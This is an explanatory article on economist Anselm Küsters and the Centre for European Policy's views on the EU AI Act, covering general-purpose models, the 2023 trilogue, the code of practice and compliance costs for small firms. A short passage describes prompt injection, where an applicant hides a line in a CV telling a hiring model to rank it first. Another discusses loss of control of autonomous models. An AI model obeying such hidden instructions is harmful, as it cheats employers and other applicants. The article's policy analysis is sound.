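# Anselm Küsters and the Centre for European Policy on the EU AI Act

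## Küsters, the Centre for European Policy and the AI Act

Anselm Küsters is a German economist and historian who works on EU digital policy. Since 2022 he has headed the digital department of the Centre for European Policy (Centrum für Europäische Politik, or cep), a market-oriented think tank in Freiburg and Berlin. Much of his writing there concerns the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which regulates artificial intelligence according to the risk it poses. He argues that the Act should cover general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT, that smaller firms can cope with the Act if the EU simplifies it, and that Europe relies too heavily on a few foreign suppliers of AI.

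### Career and historical research

Küsters studied history, German literature and economics at Heidelberg, then economic history at Oxford. From 2018 he took a master's degree in European law at Würzburg while writing a doctorate in history in Frankfurt, according to the CV on Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Dr. Anselm Küsters*. He finished the doctorate in 2022 and joined cep the same year, but continued his academic work. At Humboldt he is writing a habilitation, the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of future professors, on the hopes and fears that past technologies aroused and the regulation that followed. The Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Theory's profile page, *Dr. Anselm Küsters*, also lists an interim professorship in digital humanities at Stuttgart from April 2025 to March 2026, a 2026 book on digital decentralisation, *Small is beautiful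 2.0*, and a second cep post as scientific director for the Nordic countries.

His doctorate is about ordoliberalism, the school of economics that grew up in Freiburg around Walter Eucken in the 1930s. Ordoliberals want the state to set general rules that keep markets competitive and leave the outcomes alone. They would have the state break up a price-fixing cartel, but not choose which firm should lead an industry. Ordoliberalism differs from laissez-faire because its adherents fear private power as well as public power. They learned from the cartels of interwar Germany that firms left to themselves may agree not to compete. Küsters and Oakes (2021) applied those lessons to the power of today's digital companies.

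The extent of ordoliberalism's influence is disputed, and Küsters has tried to measure it with text mining, the statistical analysis of large bodies of text. One of his methods, topic modelling, groups words that tend to occur together into "topics" and estimates each topic's share of each document. *In Search of Ordoliberalism* (Küsters 2019) applies it to the annual reports of the German Council of Economic Experts, the government's economic advisers, from 1964 to 2017. He found that ordoliberal topics peaked three times, rather than running steadily through all 54 reports as they should have if ordoliberalism were the standing creed of German economic policy. *The influence of Ordoliberalism on the development of European competition policy*, from the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Theory, lists the peaks: the early 1970s, when price stability was the worry; the 1990s, when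 the East German economy needed new rules; and the eurozone crisis from 2010. Advisers seem to have turned to ordoliberal ideas when they needed a ready narrative for a domestic crisis.

The doctoral thesis asked a similar question about EU competition law, using Commission decisions and court judgments. The Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Theory's *The Making and Unmaking of Ordoliberal Language* summarises the thesis as finding that the negotiators of the founding treaties had no shared idea of what competition was. Ordoliberal scholars and advisers gained their influence later, in the 1970s and 1980s, when officials and judges had to apply the rules. In the early 2000s, the Commission adopted a "More Economic Approach", and ordoliberal vocabulary gave way to that of the Chicago School, which judges business conduct mainly by its effects on efficiency.

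Word counts can't show whether a term changed a decision, since a judge can borrow it and still rule as he or she would have anyway. Küsters partly addresses this by adding archival research and interviews with participants, and he insists that quantitative and qualitative analysis each depends on the other. His results also fit Krieger and Nientiedt's argument that the recent revival of ordoliberalism left no lasting mark on German academic economics. Küsters therefore works in a tradition whose influence his own research describes as real but intermittent, and largely past in Brussels. He also found that normative ideas last longest when someone condenses them into a vivid concept and writes it into legal rules. That seems relevant to the AI Act, where much of the fighting was over what a single term should cover.

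### What cep is

The think tank belongs to the Stiftung Ordnungspolitik, a non-profit foundation established in 2005. It has partner institutes in Paris and Rome and an office in Helsinki. In 2022, half of its experts were economists and half were lawyers, and its papers usually contain both an economic and a legal assessment. The economic test comes directly from the Freiburg School. According to its *Rechenschaftsbericht 2025*, the foundation accepts direct intervention only where the market fails to reach an efficient result and the intervention would improve on it. The lawyers ask whether the EU has the power to act, whether member states could do the job themselves, and whether the measure goes further than necessary.

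Donors provided €1.47 million of the foundation's €1.66 million income in 2025. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), shows no public grants above €10,000 and no lobbying on behalf of clients, but it doesn't name the donors. cep's *Centrum für Europäische Politik* describes the institute as "free from vested interests and party-political influence", which is hard for outsiders to check without the donors' names. cep (2022) lists among its principles that the EU should keep regulation and bureaucracy to the necessary minimum. An institute that holds this principle will find fault with most new rules, so its approval of a strict one is more informative than its criticism.

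cep's *Publication Archive* explains the four kinds of paper that matter here. A cepAdhoc is a quick comment on a current issue, a cepInput offers ideas on a current challenge, and a cepStudy examines a policy at length. A cepPolicyBrief (cepAnalyse in German) reviews a specific EU proposal. cep staff sign their papers by name, and their colleagues do not necessarily share the positions in them.

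### How the AI Act works

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it in 2024. It entered into force that August, and its duties start in stages. For the most part it regulates AI by use, so face-matching software that has no special duties attached when it sorts a photo album may be heavily regulated when it is used at a border post.

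The AI Act bans a short list of practices. Nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people into significant harm or exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. The Act also bans predicting crimes from a personality profile alone and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. The remaining bans cover social scoring and certain biometric systems, and cep had views on both.

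A high-risk AI system is legal but comes with a long list of duties. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device or a lift. Others fall into one of eight areas in the Act's Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas escapes the label if it performs only a minor task, such as sorting incoming documents, and does not profile people. The provider, meaning the firm that puts the system on the market under its own name, must manage risks over the system's whole life, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. It must also show before the sale that the system conforms. (A 2026 amendment,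 the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the rules for high-risk systems.)

Some transparency duties apply at every level of risk. People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, providers of generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable way, and companies or authorities that publish deepfakes must disclose them. The Act imposes almost no duties on most other software, such as spam filters.

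A general-purpose AI model does not fit this scheme well because it has no single use to classify. The same model can draft a poem, a contract and a medical letter. The Act therefore covers such models in a separate chapter. Providers must document the model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities are among the most advanced and its failures could do damage across the EU.

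The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would pass that threshold in about twelve days. The provider must then notify the Commission, though it may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission may also designate models below the threshold. Providers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet these duties.

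The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities enforce most of the others. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

### cep's objections to the 2021 draft, and what became of them

cep published its review of the Commission's draft in December 2021, before Küsters arrived. Its authors were the economist Matthias Kullas and the lawyer Lukas Harta. Their English summary, Kullas and Harta (2021), in *European Artificial Intelligence Act (cepPolicyBrief COM2021 206)*, gives a largely positive verdict. The full analysis, Harta and Kullas (2021), in *Europäisches Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz*, calls the strict duties for high-risk systems appropriate because these systems are more dangerous, and welcomes their restriction to eight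 areas because it keeps AI cheap everywhere else. The authors also liked that the rules would bind foreign providers and so put European ones on an equal footing.

Their most ordoliberal objection was that the law should not single out AI. They argued that rules should target harms and stay neutral about technology, and they saw no reason for the EU to ban social scoring only when AI does it. The Act adopted none of this, so it does not cover an authority that scores citizens with a paper points table.

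Harta and Kullas had more success with the definition of AI, where cep got about half of what it wanted. The draft covered any software that used techniques from a list, which included logic-based programming and ordinary statistics, so it would have applied to programs that firms had run for years. Harta and Kullas wanted a test of whether a system learns and decides autonomously. The 2024 text drops the list and defines AI as a system that has some degree of autonomy and "infers" from its input how to produce an output. A recital in the preamble excludes software that merely executes rules written by people. But learning is optional, so a system that never changes after its release can still count as AI, and so can a logic-based one if it draws inferences.

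The lawmakers conceded almost entirely on training data. The draft required data sets to be complete and free of errors, which Harta and Kullas called impossible. A company's staff records, for instance, are never complete, because the company keeps hiring. The final Article 10 requires this only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose.

The remaining main objections were all calls for stricter rules, which is more surprising from a market-oriented institute. The draft banned social scoring only by public authorities, but Harta and Kullas pointed out that social media and cloud companies also hold enough personal data to score people. The 2024 ban covers private firms too, and it goes further than cep did by making no exception for consent. Harta and Kullas would have let companies score people who had received clear information and validly consented. As in the draft,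 a score is illegal only if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour, so ordinary credit scoring stays legal as a high-risk use.

The draft required little more than informing people who were subject to emotion recognition or to systems that use biometric data to sort people by traits such as ethnicity or sexual orientation. Harta and Kullas saw a grave intrusion into privacy and doubted that anyone can reliably read political or sexual orientation from a face. They asked for a closed list of permitted purposes. The Act gives cep much of the protection it wanted, but it does so by banning certain uses instead of listing the permitted ones. It bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and most biometric sorting by traits such as race, political opinion, religion or sexual orientation.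 Other emotion recognition is high-risk but legal, so a shop may still use it to read customers' moods if the system meets the high-risk duties and data protection law allows it.

On biometric identification, the final law includes a weaker form of the distinction cep wanted. The draft restricted police use of live face recognition in public places but not the later analysis of recordings. Harta and Kullas objected that it makes little difference to the person identified whether this happens at once or 24 hours later. They cared more about whether the police were investigating a specific event or watching everybody. The final law still treats live and delayed identification differently, but it forbids untargeted police use of delayed searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and usually requires authorisation within 48 hours.

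The lesser objections had mixed fortunes:

| Request in 2021 | Text of 2024 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks of all high-risk systems | Most providers in the Annex III areas still assess themselves | No |
| Fines below €30 million or 6% of turnover | A higher maximum for banned practices, lower ones for other breaches | Partly |
| Access to source code only as a last resort | Authorities must first try other tests and audits | Yes |
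| A clear meaning for "subliminal" manipulation, so that ordinary advertising stays legal | The harm must be significant, and a recital protects lawful advertising | Mostly |
| Notice before people interact with AI | Notice at the first interaction at the latest | No |
| A stronger European AI Board, whose advice national authorities must follow or explain why not | The Board may give opinions unprompted, but nobody has to answer them | Partly |

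The row on fines doesn't show that Harta and Kullas clearly lost on the maximum. They had complained that the draft's maximum was 50% above that of the EU's data protection law, and the final maximum is 75% above it. They feared that such sums, combined with vague legal terms, would scare small companies away from AI. Lawmakers responded by capping smaller firms' fines at the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover, while large firms' fines are capped at the higher.

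The comparison is evidence that the two authors judged the draft's weak points well, but it doesn't prove that cep changed the law. The EU's data protection authorities had called for a ban on private social scoring and on most emotion recognition in June 2021, six months before the cep paper, and many in the European Parliament wanted the same.

Harta and Kullas did not foresee general-purpose models, and neither did the Commission, whose draft had no rules for them. They had noticed that many AI systems serve both risky and harmless purposes, but took this as a reason to regulate uses rather than the systems themselves. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The earliest paper on Küsters's staff page at cep, a cepAdhoc on AI as a systemic risk, appeared on 9 December.

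## Why general-purpose AI should fall under the Act

In *AI as Systemic Risk in a Polycrisis* (December 2022), Küsters was worried about software that makes predictions, such as which card payments are fraudulent or where the police should patrol, rather than about chatbots. "Polycrisis" is the historian Adam Tooze's word for several shocks that interact and do more damage together than they would separately. Predictive software learns from past data, most of it from calm years. Major financial crises happen about once every 25 years on average, so even a firm that wants to train a model on crises has few to choose from, and the data tends to be patchy.

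His best example comes from the first Covid lockdowns. Large banks use fraud-detection software from FICO, an American company. The software had learned a pattern in which people shopped far more in person than online, so when customers suddenly moved online it recommended refusing millions of legitimate purchases. According to the Reuters report that Küsters cites, FICO's analysts noticed the problem and adjusted the system, and banks ended up refusing few customers. The case therefore supports human monitoring, which Küsters also wants, more than the idea that AI can halt payments. Around the same time, the credit scores of Ant Group in China became less reliable, both because borrowers were under financial stress and because the scores drew on hobbies and shopping habits, which the lockdown had changed.

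In each of these cases, a single system failed when conditions changed. Systemic risk involves many systems failing at once, and Küsters gives no measured case of that. The FICO case comes closest, because one vendor's mistake could have reached many banks on the same day. The mechanism is plausible, though, and the economists Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list "model uniformity" among five features of AI that could amplify risks in the financial system.

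Küsters wanted the AI Act to impose stricter rules during crises. In a war or a pandemic, systems that normally have only light transparency duties would have to meet the rules for high-risk systems, and firms would have to publish the key findings of their AI audits. The first proposal would be hard to put into practice. A firm must meet most high-risk duties before it sells a system, which can take months, whereas the Covid lockdowns came within days. A firm could comply in time only if it had prepared before the crisis, and then the system might as well be classed as high-risk permanently. Officials would also have to declare the crisis, which would give them the kind of discretion that ordoliberals usually distrust. The final Act has no such provision. Its Article 46 even loosens the rules for exceptional reasons such as public security, by allowing authorities to let a high-risk system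 onto the market before its checks are complete.

### The ChatGPT paper and its five pillars

Six weeks later, Küsters (2023) turned to language models in *ChatGPT erfordert mehr digitale Mündigkeit* ("ChatGPT requires more digital maturity"). He begins by explaining that a language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, which need not be true. He went through a public database of about 150 errors that users had reported, most of them ChatGPT's, and found mainly false facts and faulty logic, mathematics or physical reasoning. Models have improved greatly since, but his legal argument doesn't depend on the number of errors.

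His first remedy was education. He wanted schools, universities and public campaigns to teach "digitale Mündigkeit", by which he means using these tools with some understanding of how they work. He opposed a ban. He also opposed detailed regulation, because nobody knew where the technology was heading and precise rules might block useful developments.

Education is of limited help to a firm that can't see inside the model it is paying for, and Küsters looked to the law to address this problem. The Digital Markets Act applies to gatekeepers, and OpenAI was much too small to be one. The Digital Services Act, which covers online intermediaries, would become relevant only if Microsoft built ChatGPT into its search engine Bing. That left the AI Act, which lawmakers were already extending to general-purpose AI. Küsters welcomed the extension because the models are complex, opaque and risky. He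 added that leaving them out would shift legal responsibility from the developers to the users of their systems, which would be a heavy burden for small European firms and start-ups. He credits this argument to ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI.

He then proposed that policymakers confine themselves to five "pillars":

- **Transparency.** Developers should disclose which texts they trained a model on and what logic its algorithms follow, so that outsiders can compare models properly.
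- **Competition.** No provider's programming interface should become a bottleneck for other industries. If one did, the EU could treat the provider as a gatekeeper.
- **Fair access.** Europeans should be able to rely on access to the technology, if necessary through a large European model built with public money.
- **Standards that protect users' control.** Developers should have to build in limits against hate speech, monitor output for disinformation and lock out abusive users. People who publish generated text should document the prompts they used.
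- **Intellectual property and personal data.** Küsters mostly asks questions here, such as whether authors should have to consent to the use of their work in training, or receive payment for it.

Disclosure and open competition fit Küsters's preference for framework rules, but the other measures do not. A duty to monitor output for disinformation is much more intrusive, since it makes a private company decide what is false. A publicly funded model is industrial policy, which would first have to pass cep's own test of market failure. Küsters concedes that such measures may look radical, but argues that the alternative is lasting dependence on opaque models whose value judgements outsiders cannot trace.

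The 2024 Act's duties for model providers cover much of the first pillar and some of the fifth. The Act leaves competition to other laws and does not require anyone to publish their prompts.

### A hiring tool built on an American model

An example makes the argument about responsibility easier to judge. Suppose a start-up in Leipzig sells software that ranks job applicants and sends each CV to a large American model. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the Act, and the start-up counts as the tool's provider. The table compares each party's duties under the 2024 Act with its duties under the same Act without the chapter on general-purpose models. The last two rows assume that the postponed high-risk rules are in force.

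| Task | Model inside the Act | Model outside the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tell firms that build on the model what it can and can't do | American developer | American developer, if the start-up can get this into the contract |
| Publish a summary of the training content | American developer | Nobody |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them | American developer, if the model is among the most capable | Nobody |
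| Manage the hiring tool's risks, document it and show that it conforms | Start-up | Start-up |
| Supervise the tool in use and inform applicants | Employer | Employer |

The start-up has the same duties in both columns, so it is slightly misleading to say that responsibility moves from one party to the other, at least under the Act as adopted. The start-up does gain information that makes its duties easier to meet.

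Suppose the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The start-up can discover this by submitting the same CV under different names, but it can't tell whether the cause lies in its own software or in the model. If the Act covers the model, the developer must at least describe the type and origin of the training data and how it curated the data. The start-up still doesn't see the data. The Act also doesn't require the developer of an ordinary model to fix a bias that appears only in hiring. The start-up has to correct the ranking, find another model or withdraw the product.

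This benefit is real, but smaller than Küsters's wording suggests. A firm with ten employees has little chance of negotiating documentation terms with one of the world's largest AI companies. Having the developer describe the model once is also cheaper than having thousands of customers investigate it separately. An ordoliberal should find this attractive, because a general rule makes up for a lack of bargaining power without dictating what anyone builds.

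### Regulate the use or the model?

The legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer made the opposing case in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), arguing that regulation should generally focus on concrete high-risk applications and not on the pre-trained model. Their position makes most sense as a response to the Council's draft of December 2022, under which general-purpose models used for high-risk purposes would have had to meet the high-risk duties. The American developer in the example would then have had to manage the risks of hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and border control, even if most of its customers only wanted help with emails. Only the largest companies could have afforded to try, so a rule meant to protect small firms might have left them with fewer suppliers.

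Küsters knew of this objection. He reported in January 2023 that lawyers, including Hacker and Engel, thought it impossible to set up a risk management system for every possible use of such a model. He didn't answer them, and his preference for framework rules suggests he had some sympathy with their point.

The two sides disagreed less than their slogans suggested. Hacker, Engel and Mauer also wanted minimum standards for all large generative models, and a duty for developers and downstream firms to cooperate. The Act takes roughly this approach. A firm that sells a hiring tool must meet the duties for hiring, while the model's developer has a shorter list of its own. The legal scholars were right about the Council's draft, but Küsters was also right that the model needed some rules.

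### The trilogue dispute of November 2023

By autumn 2023 the trilogue had reached "foundation models", as most people then called them. Parliament wanted obligations for all their developers, according to the German AI Association (2023), and the negotiators had made progress on a graduated scheme with stricter requirements for more powerful models. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis 2023) recounts that the talks stalled on 10 November over opposition from Germany, France and Italy. Ten days later, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on a joint paper in which the three governments rejected statutory rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the time being.

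Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, supported them, arguing that providers can't foresee all the uses of their models and so can't assess the risks effectively, and that models develop so fast that fixed rules would soon be out of date. The first argument is a reason not to make providers manage the risks of every use, but hardly a reason to exempt them from documenting their models, since a developer knows what it trained a model on, whoever the customers are. The second argument is stronger, because a more efficient training method can produce an equally capable model that stays below the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. The lawmakers partly addressed this objection by letting the Commission amend the threshold and by leaving much of the detail to a code of practice.

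The three governments' proposal was stricter than "self-regulation" suggests. It would have required developers to publish model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's abilities and limits, but with no sanctions at first. The dispute therefore mattered to the start-up in Leipzig mainly because the American developer could initially have published a useless model card without penalty.

Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the governments' change of course to pressure from their domestic AI companies. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules. On 8 December, the negotiators reached a political agreement that included the Act's current two tiers.

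Little is on record about what Küsters himself said during these months. *Weniger KI-Risiken durch mehr Wettbewerb* ("Less AI risk through more competition"), which he wrote with Henning Vöpel, a member of cep's board, came out on 25 January 2024, almost seven weeks after the deal. In it, Küsters and Vöpel explain the dispute in retrospect, writing that France and Germany were unwilling to put obstacles in the way of their national champions, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. They also cite two blog posts from 2023, one by Küsters and one by both of them, to support the views that AI needs flexible regulation and that licensing developers would hold back competition, but someone on either side of the November dispute could have held both views.

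The think tank itself took a clear position three days after the deal. In cep's *EU AI Act* (2023), an unsigned comment, the institute rejected the three governments' proposal because commercial pressure on a few dominant firms made self-regulation too weak to ensure safe models. It called the agreement welcome from an ordoliberal perspective because "liability is placed where it is effective". Without rules for developers, small firms would have had to "blindly vouch for the quality of the black boxes" they received. This is very close to Küsters's argument of January 2023, but without a signature it counts as cep's view only. (Liability is also a loose word here. The Act imposes duties and fines, while other laws decide who pays damages to a rejected applicant.)

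In their January 2024 paper, Küsters and Vöpel wanted the EU to implement the Act quickly, but called regulation alone a second-best solution. They thought that a market with a handful of AI developers rewards speed over care, because each firm hopes to win the whole market and then defend it. With more choice, informed customers could pick the safer products, and careful firms would have a reason to show how careful they are. Governments face a similar problem. If other countries don't regulate, each does best by not regulating either, and all end up worse off than if they had agreed on common rules. A bloc without leading AI companies of its own loses less from strict rules on foreign providers. This helps explain why the Act appealed to many Europeans, though European customers also lose if those providers delay or withhold products.

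Küsters and Vöpel also returned to the worry of 2022, claiming that more competition among language-model providers would reduce the risk of AI destabilising the financial system. This is a reasonable guess, because banks that use different models are less likely to make the same mistake. But they cite only the systemic-risk paper, which doesn't compare markets with few and many providers. They also claim that existential risk from AI is higher in an oligopoly than under either monopoly or fragmented competition, but they offer no data for this and infer it by analogy from research on innovation. Their premise has also weakened, since Küsters and Kullas found in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* in January 2026 that competition between models was working. The case for documentation duties still holds, because a model can be opaque even in a competitive market.

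### Rules for the Commission and rules inside the model

In 2024 Küsters made two proposals that went beyond the Act. The first appeared in May, shortly before the European elections, in *Anticipating AI Instead of Preventing It* (Küsters, 2024). He argued that the next Commission should prepare the EU's own institutions for rapid change as well as regulate or subsidise AI. He wanted officials to automate routine tasks, use AI for better forecasts and work across departments and national borders. He also wanted them to experiment with policies and improve them step by step, as programmers do with software.

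This is in some tension with his 2022 warning that predictive AI fails when conditions change abruptly, above all in the public sector. A Commission that relies on it for forecasts would need the audits and human checks he asked for then. Frequent revision of policy also hurts the firms he wants to protect, because the Leipzig start-up can plan around a strict rule more easily than around one that may change every year. Step-by-step improvement seems better suited to guidance and administrative practice than to the duties themselves.

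The second proposal was to build rules into the AI systems. *In Search of "Laws of Robotics"* (Küsters and Wörsdörfer, 2024) started from two private rulebooks. OpenAI's Model Spec of May 2024 set out how its models should behave. It gave OpenAI's instructions priority over those of developers who build on the model, and developers' instructions priority over the user's. "Constitutional AI", a method associated with OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers against written principles and to learn from the revised versions. The model then learns from an AI system's judgements about which answers follow the principles better.

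Manuel Wörsdörfer, a professor of computer ethics at the University of Maine, contributed to the paper a list of nine principles that he calls "ordoliberalism 2.0". They include human rights, privacy, non-discrimination, transparency and accountability. Their link to the Freiburg School is the idea of a constitution, meaning a few stable rules that everyone knows in advance. The authors describe the nine as a flexible framework, which is wise, because they can conflict. Checking whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, for example, requires data on applicants' ethnicity, but privacy is a reason not to collect it.

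Küsters and Wörsdörfer favoured the system prompt as a practical tool. This is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. In hiring software, it might include an instruction to disregard age and sex. They argued that regulators concentrate too much on evaluating models afterwards and should also look at these instructions, which companies write and the public often can't read. Küsters compared such precautions to the brakes and airbags that manufacturers fit before a car goes on sale.

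The comparison overstates how reliable system prompts are, because a model may not follow its instructions. An applicant can hide a line in a CV that tells the model to rank that CV first, and sometimes this works. The authors pointed out that an exception in the Model Spec might invite such attacks. Publishing system prompts would still be useful because it would show what a company intended, but a regulator would have to test whether the model follows them.

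Deciding who should write the rules is harder. Anthropic had asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution for a model, but Küsters and Wörsdörfer observed that the company's developers still interpreted the answers and decided how to use them. Küsters and Wörsdörfer were also wary of the state. Researchers at Zhejiang University and Ant Group had developed a technique that makes a model hard to retrain for forbidden purposes, and a government could use it against dissent as easily as against crime. The two proposed "mini-publics", small groups of citizens who would deliberate on the rules.

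The question became more pressing in January 2026, when Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe the 84-page document as an attempt to instil values by explaining the reasons for them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that a team in San Francisco chose the values for a system used in dozens of countries, and that such a thorough document closes questions the public should debate. A contributor to Lawfare warns of the opposite danger, that governments may try to rewrite such constitutions to confine models to certain views, which in the United States raises questions of free speech. Mini-publics would partly avoid both problems, but someone would still have to turn the citizens' wishes into instructions a model can follow, and developers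 are currently best placed to do that.

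## Putting the Act into practice: the code, compliance costs and simplification

The code of practice sets out the practical details of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it in several rounds with nearly 1,000 participants. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* appeared in November 2024, and written comments were due by 28 November. cep belonged to the working group on risk taxonomy, the list of systemic risks that providers would have to look for. Küsters (2024) published his comments on the day of the deadline in *Vers une gouvernance robuste de l'IA en Europe* ("Towards robust AI governance in Europe").

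### The code of practice

Küsters thought the draft was a solid basis, but wanted it to be simpler and more concrete for small companies. He suggested standard templates, specific exemptions from reporting duties and subsidised access to outside testing. He left open whether small providers should be exempt from some rules or get help meeting the same rules as everyone else. He wrote that exemptions would do more for competitiveness, but that a small company's model may still pose systemic risk. The final code of July 2025 mostly helps small companies rather than exempting them. It includes a standard form for documenting a model and lets small companies ask the AI Office for support with evaluations, but it doesn't subsidise testing. It has 12 commitments, down from 18 in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

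Küsters also wanted lighter reporting for open-source developers. The Act's exemption for them does not cover models that pose systemic risk. Küsters suggested basing the limit on how widely a model is used or how severe its effects could be, but the drafters kept the Act's limit.

His main proposal for the taxonomy was to add cascading effects, in which one failure sets off others. If many banks used the same model to assess borrowers and it responded wrongly to a sudden recession, they might all refuse credit to the same sound businesses, whose suppliers would then go unpaid. He proposed judging a risk partly by how closely a system is connected to others, whether small changes can have large effects, and how fast the damage can spread. The final code treats cascades as one of the characteristics that help make a risk systemic, along with speed and irreversibility, rather than as a separate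 risk. That is probably the better approach, because almost any of the listed risks could cascade.

The draft required providers to reassess risks at least every six months. Küsters supported this because many problems appear only once people use a model, for instance when they trust its wrong answers. He wanted providers to set up complaint channels, study usage patterns and compare versions of a model with real users, all with informed consent and anonymised data. The final code includes much of this. Providers of systemic-risk models must monitor them after release, and the suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. They must also update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

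He had less success with information bias. Küsters argued that chatbots are becoming a main way people get information, so a provider's decision about what a model may discuss affects free expression. He wanted providers to publish clear usage policies and keep content restrictions proportionate, and he preferred answering false claims to suppressing them. This is more liberal than his five pillars of January 2023, under which developers would monitor output for disinformation. The final code mentions freedom of expression only as one of many things providers should consider when they look for further risks.

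The drafters rejected Küsters's advice on "loss of control", the danger that people can no longer direct or stop a powerful autonomous model. He considered this risk speculative and suggested that a more balanced taxonomy might omit it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, similarly complained that the draft neglected current risks to fundamental rights in favour of theoretical ones (CDT 2024). The final code includes loss of control among the four risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess, together with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Large-scale discrimination, which the first draft listed, is not among the four. Küsters's advice has held up poorly, since by March 2026 he and two colleagues were themselves warning that the AI Act was not designed for AI agents that operate autonomously.

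One of his objections seems to rest on a misreading. He feared that small firms building on a model would have to disclose its architecture and number of parameters, which they may not know. Under the Act, the model's provider gives this information to the firms that build on the model.

He also suggested making certain system prompts mandatory, and reported an experiment he had run with Wörsdörfer. They put ethical questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with built-in moderation and one without, then asked them again with system prompts based on ordoliberal principles. The prompts made almost no difference to the moderated version but clearly improved the unmoderated version's answers. This result only weakly supports a legal requirement, because people who run an unmoderated model on their own computers can delete the prompt. The final code doesn't prescribe any prompts, but providers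 of systemic-risk models must show theirs to the AI Office. This partly meets Küsters and Wörsdörfer's earlier demand that regulators look at system prompts.

By March 2025 Küsters was much more critical. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, he objected that the drafters had watered down the taxonomy, restricted external audits, removed explicit protection for whistleblowers and replaced regular reassessment with occasional checks. He thought the text largely codified what big American companies already did, and that weak audit rules would also favour those companies because they can more easily do audits in-house. The final code restored some of these safeguards. Outside evaluators must normally test systemic-risk models, and signatories promise not to retaliate against staff who report problems to the authorities.

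He also asked for a threshold at which a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model, by training it further on its own data, becomes a provider with duties of its own. The Commission set one in separate guidelines in July 2025. As a rule of thumb, a firm becomes a provider if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, a level few start-ups will come near.

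Küsters can claim to have spotted several of the gaps that the drafters later closed, but he cannot take credit for closing them. The CAIDP, an American research organisation in the same working group, also protested that the third draft undermined transparency and fundamental rights.

### Can small firms gain from the Act?

In autumn 2025 Küsters turned his attention to firms that build or use high-risk AI systems. He wrote an article for Harvard Business Review with Ben Waber, who studies how companies use data about their staff, and a longer cep paper alone, *SMEs Worldwide Must Prepare Now for Europe’s New Ambitious AI Regulation* (Küsters, 2025). He argued that small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees, can benefit from the Act. Checking training data for bias, as the Act requires, should lead to more accurate products and a better reputation, "especially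 once the hype surrounding AI subsides". He advised firms to start early, plan clearly, cooperate and apply for EU funding.

The Act also makes compliance easier for SMEs in several ways:

- They get free and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm can test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it.
- They may use a simplified form for technical documentation.
- They pay lower fees for outside conformity checks.
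- Firms with fewer than ten employees may run a simpler quality management system, the set of procedures by which a provider makes sure that it meets its duties.
- Authorities must offer them training and advice.

Maximum fines are also lower for SMEs. The cap is a fixed sum or a share of turnover, whichever is lower, not "whichever is higher", as PYMNTS's *Not Just for Big Tech* warned small American firms. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most 3% of it, or €60,000, for breaching the high-risk rules.

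The argument about bias is plausible for the Leipzig start-up with its hiring tool. If the tool has learned from a decade of mostly male appointments, it may overlook good female applicants, and correcting this gives employers better recruits. But if such checks always paid for themselves, firms would carry them out without a law. Küsters's case is stronger where customers can't judge quality for themselves. A careful start-up can then offer employers its conformity documents as evidence of quality that a careless rival lacks. The advantage shrinks once every rival has the same documents, so it goes mainly to firms that comply early.

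### What compliance costs

Most small firms will pay little, because they use AI for tasks such as transcription and marketing, which Ireland's Department of Enterprise lists as typical low-risk applications. For high-risk systems, the best-known figures come from a 2021 study for the Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The researchers estimated how long each compliance task would take and multiplied the hours by a typical wage. They put the cost of compliance at about €29,000 for a system worth €170,000, or 17% of its value. This is close to an upper limit, since it assumes that the firm does none of these tasks already. The study also predates the final Act.

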